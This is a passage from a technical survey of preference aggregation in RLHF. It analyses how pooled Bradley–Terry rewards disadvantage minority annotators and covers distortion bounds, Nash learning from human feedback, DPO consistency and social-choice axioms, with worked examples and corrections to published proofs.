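In the running example, 60% of annotators value A two points above B, and 40% value it four points below. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each response half the time, the identity gives the following losses.

| Policy | Probability of A | Majority's alignment gap | Minority's alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 0.434 | 1.325 |
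| Trained on the pooled reward | 53.6% | 0.365 | 1.470 |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 35.1% | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Majority's own optimum | 88.1% | 0 | 3.176 |
| Minority's own optimum | 1.8% | 2.001 | 0 |

Compared with no training, training on the pooled reward raises the minority's loss by 0.145 and lowers the majority's by only 0.069.

Some loss is unavoidable because one policy cannot match two different optima. Lowering the probability of A reduces the minority's loss and raises the majority's, and the two losses are equal at 0.776. Every other single policy gives at least one group a larger loss, so 0.776 is the lowest achievable value for the larger of the two losses. Relative to the equal-loss policy, pooling adds 0.69 to the minority's loss and reduces the majority's by 0.41.

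The compromise policy is optimal for a single reward that puts B 0.61 points above A. This reward is a weighted average of the two groups' rewards, with a weight of 0.56 on the majority's. For any number of types, the policy with the smallest worst-group loss maximizes some weighted average of the types' rewards, minus the KL penalty. One reward function is therefore enough to produce this policy, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons gives the wrong one, which here puts A 0.143 points above B.

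The loss from pooling depends on how many annotators belong to each group, unlike the loss from sharing a policy. If the minority's share falls from 40% to 20%, its alignment gap under the pooled policy rises from 1.47 to 2.25. At a share of 10% the gap is 2.69, and as the share approaches zero the gap approaches 3.18, the minority's loss under the majority's optimal policy. The pooled policy would match the compromise only if the group that prefers B made up 61% of the annotators.

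The losses also depend on the strength of the KL penalty, β. As β approaches zero, the pooled policy picks A every time, so the minority loses its full 4 points and the majority loses nothing. The best compromise then picks A a third of the time, and each group loses 1.33 points. With a large β, all the policies stay close to the reference policy, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/β. At β = 10, the minority loses 0.21 points.

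Shirali and colleagues describe a more lopsided population, in which 90% of people prefer one response by half a point and the other 10% find it offensive and value it 10.5 points below the alternative. The response still wins 56% of pooled comparisons. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, training on these comparisons reduces the majority's loss by 0.02 and raises the minority's from 4.56 to 5.20. The best compromise would leave each group with a loss of 0.63.

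A policy conditioned on the user's type can avoid the loss from sharing one policy across types, because it can follow π_u for each type. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers policies conditioned on a user's context, such as custom instructions and stored memory. If the groups do not overlap, a developer can solve a separate problem for each one. But someone who belongs to several groups can receive only one distribution over responses, and the separate solutions for those groups may conflict.

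### The impossibility theorem

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) state a general lower bound on the alignment gap of the pooled policy and call it an impossibility result. They measure the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance (TV) between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, TV is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of picking the first response, which is 0.881 − 0.018 = 0.863 in the running example.

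Their Lemma 1 concerns the reward. As before, the reward is linear, with feature vectors of length at most L, and group u has weight vector θ_u and population share w_u. If θ* is the weight vector of the pooled reward, then

‖θ* − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_u) / (4L), where ε = TV(p_u, p_j) − max over k ≠ u of TV(p_k, p_j).

Here p_u denotes the choice probabilities of group u, and j is another group used for comparison. The number ε is positive if u is further from j than every other group is.

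The proof begins with the triangle inequality. If p* denotes the pooled choice probabilities, then TV(p_u, p*) is at least TV(p_u, p_j) − TV(p_j, p*). Because p* is the weighted average of all the groups' probabilities, its distance from p_j is at most the weighted average of their distances from p_j. Group u contributes w_u TV(p_u, p_j) to this average. The other groups together contribute at most 1 − w_u times the largest of their distances. Subtracting gives

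TV(p_u, p*) ≥ (1 − w_u) ε.

Finally, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the change in the choice probabilities by 4L times the change in the weights, and dividing by 4L gives the lemma. A factor of L/2 would suffice, since the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4 and the difference of two feature vectors has length at most 2L. The lemma therefore holds with a bound eight times as large.

With two groups, the inequality for the choice probabilities holds with equality. In the running example, the distance between the pooled probability of 0.536 and the minority's 0.018 is 0.6 × 0.863 = 0.518. The majority's distance is 0.4 × 0.863 = 0.345, so the pooled reward misrepresents both groups, but the minority more.

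The inequality is much less informative with three or more groups. Suppose one group has 80% of the annotators and picks A over B with probability 0.9, and two groups with 10% each do so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.77. For the group at 0.2, the inequality guarantees a distance of at least 0.09, but the true distance is 0.57. For the group at 0.3, the true distance is 0.47, but the lemma does not apply because ε is negative for every choice of j. In their proof, Chakraborty and colleagues define the minority as the group whose preferences are furthest from the rest, which here is the 80% group.

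The lemma also assumes that some weight vector θ* reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. This is generally false for a mixture of Bradley–Terry models once there are three responses, as the example with rewards (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) showed. When the fit is inexact, the triangle inequality still guarantees that the fitted probabilities differ from the group's own by at least (1 − w_u)ε minus the error of the fit. In the three-response example with equally frequent pairs, the first group picks A over C with probability 0.982, the pooled probability is 0.551 and the fitted one is 0.598. The guaranteed difference falls from 0.431 to 0.384, so the misfit changes the conclusion only slightly. A large enough misfit could reduce the bound to zero.

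Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao in their acknowledgements for finding a bug in an earlier proof of Lemma 1. The current proof is correct if the assumption about θ* holds.

### Errors in the step from reward to policy

Theorem 1 converts the error in the reward into an alignment gap:

alignment gap ≥ λ c ε(1 − w_u) / (64 β² L²).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΨᵀΨ, where the rows of Ψ are the feature vectors of the responses, and c is a lower bound on the probability that the policies give to any response. (The paper writes 1/L_π for c.)

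The proof contains several errors. Its first step is that the gap is at least half the squared distance between the two policies. But the identity and Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the KL divergence, give a factor of β/2 instead of 1/2, so this step can fail when β is below 1. The proof then passes from probabilities to their logarithms, where the factor c should be c². Next, it replaces the log-probabilities with rewards divided by β but omits Z(x), so adding a constant to a group's reward would increase the bound even though the group's optimal policy stays the same.

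The last error is a missing square. The bound now contains the squared distance between θ* and θ_u, so Lemma 1 should enter as ε²(1 − w_u)²/(16L²). Chakraborty and colleagues square 4L but leave ε(1 − w_u) unsquared. Since ε(1 − w_u) is less than 1, the stated bound is larger than the proof justifies.

A small example shows that Theorem 1 is false as stated. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one values response A 0.01 points above response B while the other values it 0.01 points below. The pooled comparisons split evenly, so a reward of zero for both responses fits them exactly, and with a uniform reference policy the pooled policy is also uniform. By the identity, each group's alignment gap at β = 1 is 0.0000125. If the only feature is ½ for A and −½ for B, the theorem's lower bound on this gap is 0.000039, about three times the true value. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.0037 and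 the true gap is 0.000125, so the bound is about 30 times too large.

The identity yields a correct version for one prompt with two responses. The pooled and the group's own choice probabilities differ by at least ε(1 − w_u). Because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, the two reward differences must then be at least 4ε(1 − w_u) apart. Expanding the KL divergence to second order gives

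alignment gap ≥ 8c(1 − c) ε²(1 − w_u)² / β,

where c is the smallest probability that either policy gives to either response. This bound is quadratic in the diversity and has 1/β in place of 1/β². It agrees with the true gap in the example of the two nearly identical groups. The qualitative claim of the theorem therefore survives in this case, in that the bound grows with a group's distinctiveness and shrinks with its share.

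Neither version of the bound gives a good estimate of a large gap. In the running example at β = 1, the minority's true loss is 1.47, the corrected bound is 0.038 and the bound in Theorem 1 is 0.0003. Much of this discrepancy comes from the factor c. The minority's own policy gives A a probability of only 1.8%, and this probability falls roughly as e^(−4/β) as β shrinks. Both bounds therefore tend to zero while the minority's true loss approaches 4.

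The word "impossibility" can also suggest more than the theorem proves. By the identity, the alignment gap is zero only if π equals π_u, so any single policy has a positive gap for at least one of two groups with different optimal policies. This includes the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues recommend instead, which maximizes the value of the worst-off group. The theorem does not compare the pooled policy with other shared policies, so it cannot show that pooling is worse than the alternatives, though examples like the 60/40 population do.

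### Compromises that pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Pooling can also hide which response is the best compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large parties and three responses. One party assigns A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other assigns them 0, ½ and 1. The parties' reward differences are opposite for every pair, so the pooled probability of preferring either response in a pair is ½. The pooled reward is therefore the same for all three responses, although only B gives both parties a positive reward.

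More data or a better algorithm would not help. Suppose the two parties in another population assign rewards of (½, 1, 0) and (½, 0, 1). Every pooled probability is again ½, but now A is the compromise. A learner given only unlinked comparisons without party labels gets the same data from both populations, so it must treat them alike. If it always outputs B, each party gets ½ in the first population, but one party gets 0 in the second. If it always outputs A, the reverse happens. With party labels, the learner could fit each party's reward separately and find the compromise in both populations.

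This argument is limited if a policy may randomize, because it can then pick each of the three responses a third of the time. This gives every party an expected reward of (1 + ½ + 0)/3 = ½, in either population. No policy can give both parties more than this, because their rewards add up to 1 for every response. When the reference policy is uniform, training on the pooled reward produces this same policy, because the pooled reward is constant and leaves the reference policy unchanged. Pooling then causes no loss, even though the pooled data contain no information about the compromise.

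The result is worse if the reference policy already favours one response. Suppose it picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The pooled policy does the same, which gives one party in the first population 0.7 and the other 0.3. Zhong and colleagues also point out that chance variation in a finite sample may make A or C look best. With 10,000 direct comparisons of A and C, the standard error of their log-odds is about 0.02. An error of this size changes the policy's odds between the two responses by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1 and by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.01.

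Whether a lottery is acceptable also depends on the objective. If we judge each answer by the reward of the party that likes it least, B always scores ½, while the uniform lottery scores 0 two-thirds of the time and 1/6 on average. The lottery also does worse if we multiply the parties' rewards for each answer and then take the average, which gives ¼ for B and 1/12 for the lottery. If we instead compute each party's expected reward first and then multiply, both get ¼. Randomizing makes up for the missing labels only when a party's good answers can compensate it for its bad ones. Such compensation seems reasonable for something like the length of answers, but much less so for answers that a party finds degrading.

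Even under expected reward, the lottery succeeds here only because B lies halfway between the other two responses. Suppose the first party's rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, in an unknown order, and the second party's are 1 minus these. All pooled probabilities are still ½. A learner with labels could give each party 0.5 by randomizing equally between the response that the first party values at 1 and the one it values at 0. Without labels, any policy gives the first party 0.6 and the second party 0.4 on average over the six possible orders, so the second party gets at most 0.4 in at least one order.

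### Experiments with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their argument in 2024 with simulated annotators and models that are small by today's standards. The smaller experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews from IMDb. A sentiment classifier stood in for the 80% majority, which preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred shorter ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote clearly positive reviews but did not keep them short.

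These two groups hardly conflict, since neither cares about what the other wants. A short positive review would please both, so most of the minority's loss here comes from pooling. The logistic curve explains how pooling can weaken the minority's preference so much. Suppose each group values its own feature at 4 points and is indifferent to the other. When two reviews differ only in sentiment, the pooled reward difference is 2.05, and when they differ only in length, it is 0.39. The pooled reward still favours brevity, but only about a tenth as strongly as the minority does.

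In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, one preferring answers a primary school pupil could understand and the other preferring answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups, trained one reward model on the mixture and measured how often it agreed with each group. The last column of the table is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training annotators.

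| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Equal weights | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing. Most of the fall occurs in the first step, from 1:1 to 2:1. All eight group accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the 28-point fall is far too large to be chance.

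The weighted column shows why a developer might not notice the minority's errors. Chakraborty and colleagues report an overall accuracy that counts the groups equally, and it falls steadily as the minority shrinks. But a developer who tests the model on comparisons from the same mix of annotators would see an accuracy of 0.689 at 10:1, slightly higher than at 1:1, because a smaller minority's errors count for less in the total.

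At a 1:1 ratio, the two groups' accuracies sum to 1.37. If both groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, the sum would be 1, because every prediction that was right for one group would be wrong for the other. So the groups must have either agreed on many pairs, where pooling does no harm, or judged different pairs.

The evidence about the final policies is much weaker. The researchers trained the language model Tulu2-7B against each reward, had it answer 50 prompts, and asked GPT-4 whether its answers were better than the original model's. They repeated this with two more pairs of groups, one that disagreed about whether answers should be concise or informative and one about whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. The table gives the win rates by the minority's criterion.

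| Training | School or PhD level | Concise or informative | Friendly or unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min method | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

With one judgement for each of 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 points for a win rate near 50% and about 10 points for the difference between two independent win rates. The minority's win rate falls by 7 to 8 points in each column as the ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1, and a fall of that size in a single column could easily be chance. All three columns show a fall, but they are not independent because they share the same 50 prompts and judge. These standard errors are approximate, since some of the published rates, such as 51.97%, cannot come from exactly 50 judgements.

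The max-min method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward to each group and trains for whichever group currently does worst. In the experiment, its training data seem to have contained equal numbers of annotators from both groups, so the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1:1. Its advantage for the minority there is 8, 2 and 3 points, compared with 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 models. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would have noticed the difference.

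### Tests since 2024

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the IMDb experiment with minorities of different sizes. The max-min method also served the minority badly when the minority was small. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the annotators, the share that Chakraborty and colleagues had used. The method avoids the distortion caused by pooling, but it has to estimate the minority's reward from the minority's comparisons alone. The error bound for such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If all comparisons are equally informative, the bound for a group that supplies 5% of the data is about 4.4 times as large as the bound for a group that supplies the other 95%. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a rival method, and their groups are also simulated.

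*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested a pooled reward on 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and 41.2% and 40.3% for the other two. The researchers attribute this gap to a majority dominating the pooled reward, but each group had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The test was also very small, with 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A quarter of the raters were held out for testing, which leaves about 80 test comparisons per group and standard errors of more than 5 points. The overall accuracy of 46.9% is below chance, so the pooled model may have learned little about any group. Training separate rewards for three clusters of raters raised overall accuracy to 67.9%. This suggests that the raters' preferences were learnable and that pooling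 obscured them, but it is little evidence about the effect of group size.

*PAFO* (2026) starts from the premise that a reward model trained on mixed data is oriented towards the majority. To correct this, its method continues training on the minority's comparisons.

Testing the effect on human annotators is harder because someone must first decide who belongs to the minority. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses human judgements of Reddit summaries with real annotator IDs, but the preference groups in these data are unknown. It studies the effect of group size on synthetic data with four groups instead, comparing ten annotators in each group with an uneven split of 15, 15, 5 and 5. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, real participants rated individually tuned models only 1.46 points higher on average than the model trained on pooled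 preferences. A small group could lose much more without noticeably changing that average. If 5% of the participants had rated the pooled model 20 points lower than the individually tuned one and everyone else had been indifferent, the average difference would have been 1 point.

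## How much average benefit pooled training can lose

A policy can fail a minority and still serve the population well on average, if the majority gains more than the minority loses. But in the running example, training on pooled comparisons favours A even though B is better by 0.4 points on average. The training method affects how much average benefit is lost, but no method can avoid the part of the loss that comes from the data.

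### A loss that no method can avoid

A wins 53.6% of unlinked comparisons both in the running example's mixed population and in a uniform population where every annotator values A 0.143 points above B, so these comparisons cannot distinguish the two. Let q be the probability that a model trained by a given method outputs A. Without a KL penalty, the method's expected loss in average reward is 0.4q in the mixed population, where B is better, and 0.143(1 − q) in the uniform one, where A is better. The losses are equal, at 0.105 points, when q is about 0.26. Any other q makes one of them larger, so no method can guarantee an expected loss below 0.105 points in both populations, however many comparisons it gets.

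The problem gets much worse if annotators can have stronger preferences. A win rate of 53.6% could come from a population in which 40% value A 20 points below B and the rest value A 2.1 points above B, which makes B better by 6.7 points on average. It could also come from a population in which 40% value A 20 points above B and the rest value A 1.2 points below B, which makes A better by 7.3 points on average. No method can guarantee a loss below 3.5 points in both cases, so a useful guarantee requires a limit on how strong preferences can be.

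### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang introduce such a cap in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and picks a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). Here η is the Bradley–Terry temperature, which the paper writes as β. In the terms used so far, a user's reward is ηu, so η is the largest reward difference any user can have. Despite the name, a higher η makes choices less random.

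A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy achieves the best possible average for every population. With a distortion of 2, it can achieve as little as half of that average.

In the running example with η = 4, the majority's utilities could be 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's could be 0 for A and 1 for B. The average utility is then 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33. Adding 0.5 to both of the majority's utilities leaves all reward differences unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.17, so the ratio for a particular population depends partly on the arbitrary choice of zero points. The worst-case bounds hold for every choice that keeps utilities between 0 and 1.

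#### The lower bound

If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The proof constructs a population in which every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. A minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest of the population gives the special response 0 and every other response a small utility ε. At η = 4 and ε = 0.05, the win rates all equal one half if the minority makes up 9.4% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.094 and every other response 0.045, a ratio of 2.07. Because the win rates are equal, no method can identify the special response from the comparisons, and picking one of 100 responses at random will almost always miss it.

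This is possible because the logistic curve flattens. The minority's preference is 20 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a pick only about 10 times as far from one half. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* shows that the bound still holds if the method can choose each pair based on earlier answers.

A second comparison from each user would help distinguish the special response from the others. If users choose independently each time, a user who sees the special response against two different rivals picks it both times in 27.4% of cases, compared with 25% for any other response. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to several comparisons per user, but only for methods, such as RLHF, that give little probability to a response that loses every majority contest.

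The table shows how the bounds depend on η. The last column gives their upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint.

| Temperature η | Chance of picking one's worst response over one's best | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee, K(η) | Upper bound for RLHF, K(η)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

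Gölz and colleagues regard 4.6 as a plausible temperature and 2.34 as a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee.

#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, achieves this lowest distortion. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. Each policy produces a response, and the policy whose response a random annotator prefers wins. NLHF looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. Such a policy always exists, but it may have to randomize, for example when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Without a KL constraint, NLHF is the voting rule known as maximal lotteries, whose solution is also called the von Neumann winner.

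The proof of the guarantee is short. K(η) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4, divided by its average slope between 0 and η, which is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. The curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at η. If U(a) and U(b) are the average utilities of two responses, these two facts give

p(a preferred to b) − ½ ≤ η (U(a)/4 − ℓ U(b)).

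The same inequality holds when two policies each draw a response. Let π be the NLHF policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half the time against π*, the left side is at least zero. Therefore U(π)/4 ≥ ℓ U(π*), so U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ) = K(η).

This makes NLHF optimal in the worst case, but not for every population. With only two responses and no KL constraint, it always outputs the one that wins more comparisons. In the running example it outputs A, so it does no better than RLHF.

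Without a KL constraint, RLHF outputs the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues bound RLHF's distortion by K(η)² by applying the inequality twice, first to compare this response with an average response in the data and then to compare the average response with the best one. The true worst-case distortion may be smaller, since they prove only that it is at least about η for large η, which is twice the distortion of NLHF. The same bounds apply to DPO.

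### The KL constraint and the choice of pairs

A KL constraint limits how far a method can move from the reference policy, and the benchmark becomes the best policy within that limit. NLHF keeps its guarantee for every reference policy, every limit and every way of choosing pairs, as long as each pair has some chance of appearing. The same proof works because the benchmark policy is still one of the rival policies. But the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in η.

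A numerical version of their construction has η = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. Of every 1,000 users, 999 give c a utility of 1, a 0.1 and b 0. The remaining user gives b a utility of 1 and the others 0. The average utility of a is about 100 times that of b. Suppose c appears in the data 10,000 times as often as a or b. Both almost always lose to c, but b wins 0.105% of these comparisons, mostly because of the one user in 1,000 who prefers it, while a wins only 0.062%. The pooled reward for b is 0.43 higher than for a, even though a would win 73% of direct comparisons between them.

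Suppose also that the reference policy produces a and b with probability of about one half each and almost never produces c. At β = 0.1, RLHF puts 98.7% of the probability on b. A policy that moved equally far towards a would have 43 times the average utility. NLHF would favour a.

"Almost never" here must mean with a probability below 10^(−30). If the reference policy gave c even that much probability, RLHF at β = 0.1 would give most of the probability to c, which nearly everyone likes best. The example therefore works only if a response dominates the comparisons but the language model essentially never produces it.

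*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to this mismatch. The two papers share an author, Haghtalab. The new paper analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range. Let B be an upper bound on the log-ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In a representative regime of KL strengths, the distortion is proportional to ηB, up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, B is more than 69. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best possible rate. Developers can meet this condition by drawing both responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy. The constant still matters, because the optimal distortion at η = 4.6 is only 2.34, and doubling it would be a substantial further loss.

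Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF can have unbounded distortion at any temperature if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They point out that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

All these ratios describe worst cases, and a population whose members largely agree loses much less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* proves a bound on the average utility that NLHF loses with unlimited data. The loss is at most K(η) − 1 times the difference between the average utility if everyone received their own favourite response and the best average utility a single policy can achieve. This bound does not depend on where each person's utility scale has its zero. In the running example, the bound is 0.32 and the actual loss is 0.1.

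The same paper tests NLHF on human ratings of four coffees. It trains on one simulated comparison per respondent and measures utility with held-out ratings. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under a policy that could adapt to the user's group. These losses are modest even for the worst-served group, though choosing among four coffees is very different from generating open-ended text.

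### The average reward as a target

Distortion measures the loss in average utility but does not offer a way to remove it. Shirali and colleagues start from the policy that a developer with full information would want. If everyone has to share one policy, a natural aim is to maximize the average of the types' KL-regularized objectives F_u. Expected reward is linear in the reward, so

Σ_u w_u F_u(π) = E_π[Σ_u w_u r_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

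This is the standard objective with the average reward in place of a single person's reward, so training on the average reward gives the best shared policy.

In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, this policy gives A with probability 40.1%. Its average alignment gap, weighted by group size, is 0.770, compared with 0.790 for the untrained reference policy and 0.807 for the policy trained on the pooled reward. By this measure, pooled training leaves the population slightly worse off than no training.

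The argument averages people's rewards without rescaling them, so people who choose more consistently have more influence on the result. Whether this is fair depends on whether consistency reflects strength of feeling or just careful work.

Shirali and colleagues find that even minimal information about annotators can improve the estimate of the average to first order. The improvement comes from estimating the variance V in their approximation σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V, which is possible with two independent picks by the same person on the same pair but not with single picks. In the running example with all rewards halved, the average difference is −0.2. The same person picks A twice in 32.6% of cases, compared with 23.7% if annotators were identical and had the same win rate. Using this excess to estimate V moves the estimated average from −0.055 to −0.086. This is closer to −0.2 but still far off,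 and the approximation becomes unreliable when the disagreement is stronger.

### Why a consistent direct loss must ignore disagreement

The most informative case that Shirali and colleagues consider is full feedback, in which every annotator type states its preference on each pair. They show that a method can then be consistent, meaning its policy converges to the best shared policy as data accumulate. A direct loss, such as DPO's, trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward. They prove, however, that no direct loss can be both consistent and sample-efficient.

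A calculation with two equally large types shows where the conflict comes from. Let D₁ and D₂ be the types' reward differences between responses a and b. The policy implies a difference of its own, h = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)), which should converge to the average m = (D₁ + D₂)/2. Write d for (D₁ − D₂)/2, which measures how much the types disagree. With one independent pick from each type, the four possible outcomes have probabilities proportional to

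- e^m if both pick a,
- e^(−m) if both pick b,
- e^d if only the first type picks a,
- e^(−d) if only the second type picks a.

Training stops where the slope of the loss with respect to h, averaged over the outcomes, is zero. For a consistent loss, this must happen at h = m for every value of d. The slope for each outcome depends only on h and the picks, because d is not an input to the loss. But the weights e^d and e^(−d) change with d, so the average can stay at zero only if the slope is zero for both outcomes in which the picks differ. A model trained with a consistent loss therefore learns nothing from those comparisons.

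Among the unanimous comparisons, the odds of a over b are e^(2m), so applying the usual logistic loss to 2h on those comparisons is enough. The same argument works for any number of equally large types, but unanimity becomes rare as the number of types grows. With ten types that are all nearly indifferent, only about one observation in 500 is unanimous.

When annotator types differ in size, the panel needs picks from each type in proportion to its share. In the running example, a panel of three majority annotators and two minority annotators would work. Such a panel is unanimous in about one in 540 cases, and 88% of the unanimous panels choose B. That is a log-odds of −2 for A, and dividing by the five picks gives the correct average difference of −0.4. A developer who forgot this division and ran ordinary DPO on the unanimous comparisons would get a difference five times too large.

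If five annotators are drawn at random from the population instead, 67% of the unanimous panels choose A. Filtering out disputed comparisons without knowing the annotators' types therefore doesn't correct the pooled reward.

A developer who knows the types can avoid this waste by fitting a reward to each type and averaging the results, which uses every pick. In the running example, this method reaches the same precision with about 1/36 as many panels. The conflict between consistency and sample efficiency is a reason to learn rewards explicitly when annotators differ, even though DPO is convenient mainly because it skips the reward model.

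### Axioms that reward fitting can violate

The distortion bounds, like the Borda result, assume that each response can have its own score. Without this assumption, a fitted reward can misrank responses even where annotators agree. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge reward fitting by the axioms of social choice theory, which are basic requirements for voting rules. One axiom, unanimity, requires the fitted reward to rank one response above another if every annotator prefers it.

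Ge and colleagues prove that linear rewards can violate unanimity. Their theorem covers every loss function that can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one, such as the hinge loss, therefore does not solve the problem.

In an example with four responses, the two features are (0, 0) for w, (0, 1) for x, (1, −5) for y and (10, 5) for z. The feature weights are 1 and 0.1 for 60% of annotators and −1 and 0.1 for the other 40%, and each annotator always picks the response with the higher reward under their own weights. Every annotator therefore prefers x to w. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices on all six pairs has weights of about 0.058 and −0.022, so it ranks w above x.

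This happens because y and z each beat w with 60% of the votes, although y differs from w by 1 unit of the first feature and z differs by 10. A linear reward that used only the first feature would predict about 51% for y and 60% for z. A negative weight on the second feature raises the prediction for y, which improves the overall fit more than the error on x and w worsens it. The practical effect is small here, since even at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of x against w by only about 0.8.

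Using a larger model does not automatically avoid the failure. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows it also occurs with richer classes of rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a different algorithm for linear rewards, which violates unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real preferences.

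In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile such failures with RLHF's practical success. Halpern and colleagues cite this paper for the link between majority labels and the Copeland rule described earlier. The result requires a separate score for each response and a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Under these conditions, any response that beats every other by majority gets the highest fitted reward.

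Even without majority labels, the pooled reward agrees with the majority on every pair if, whenever a majority prefers a to b, a also does at least as well as b against every third response. The Borda count of a is then higher than that of b, provided that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. Populations that fit a single Bradley–Terry reward satisfy the condition on third responses. The earlier counterexample violates it because b beats c by a larger majority than a does.

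A pooled reward can agree with majorities and still rank a response above one with a higher average reward. This happens in the running example, which meets the condition trivially because it has only two responses.

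## When annotator types can be recovered from comparisons

A developer who knows every annotator's type can fit a separate reward to each type and avoid the distortion that pooling causes. But few preference datasets record types, so the developer would usually have to infer them from the comparisons, which may be impossible even with unlimited data.

A mixture's parameters are each type's rewards and its share of the population. With unlimited data, we would know the probability of every recorded outcome. The mixture is identifiable if no other parameters produce the same probabilities, apart from two harmless differences. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so we can set one response's reward to zero for each type. Swapping the types' labels, along with their shares and rewards, doesn't change the population, so "identifiable" always means "identifiable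 up to relabelling the types".

A model is strictly identifiable if its parameters can be recovered whatever their values. It is generically identifiable if the parameter values that cannot be recovered form a set of measure zero, as a line does in a plane. Parameters drawn from a continuous distribution fall in such a set with probability zero.

### Opposite tastes and random picks

Suppose half of the annotators have reward r and the other half have reward −r. Let D be the difference r(a) − r(b). The probability that a random annotator picks a is

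½σ(D) + ½σ(−D) = ½,

because σ(−D) = 1 − σ(D). Every comparison looks like a coin flip, whatever r is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this example to prove that the types are not strictly identifiable from one comparison per annotator. The two parties with rewards (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1) are of this form once we subtract ½ from every reward, which is why their pooled comparisons could not reveal the compromise.

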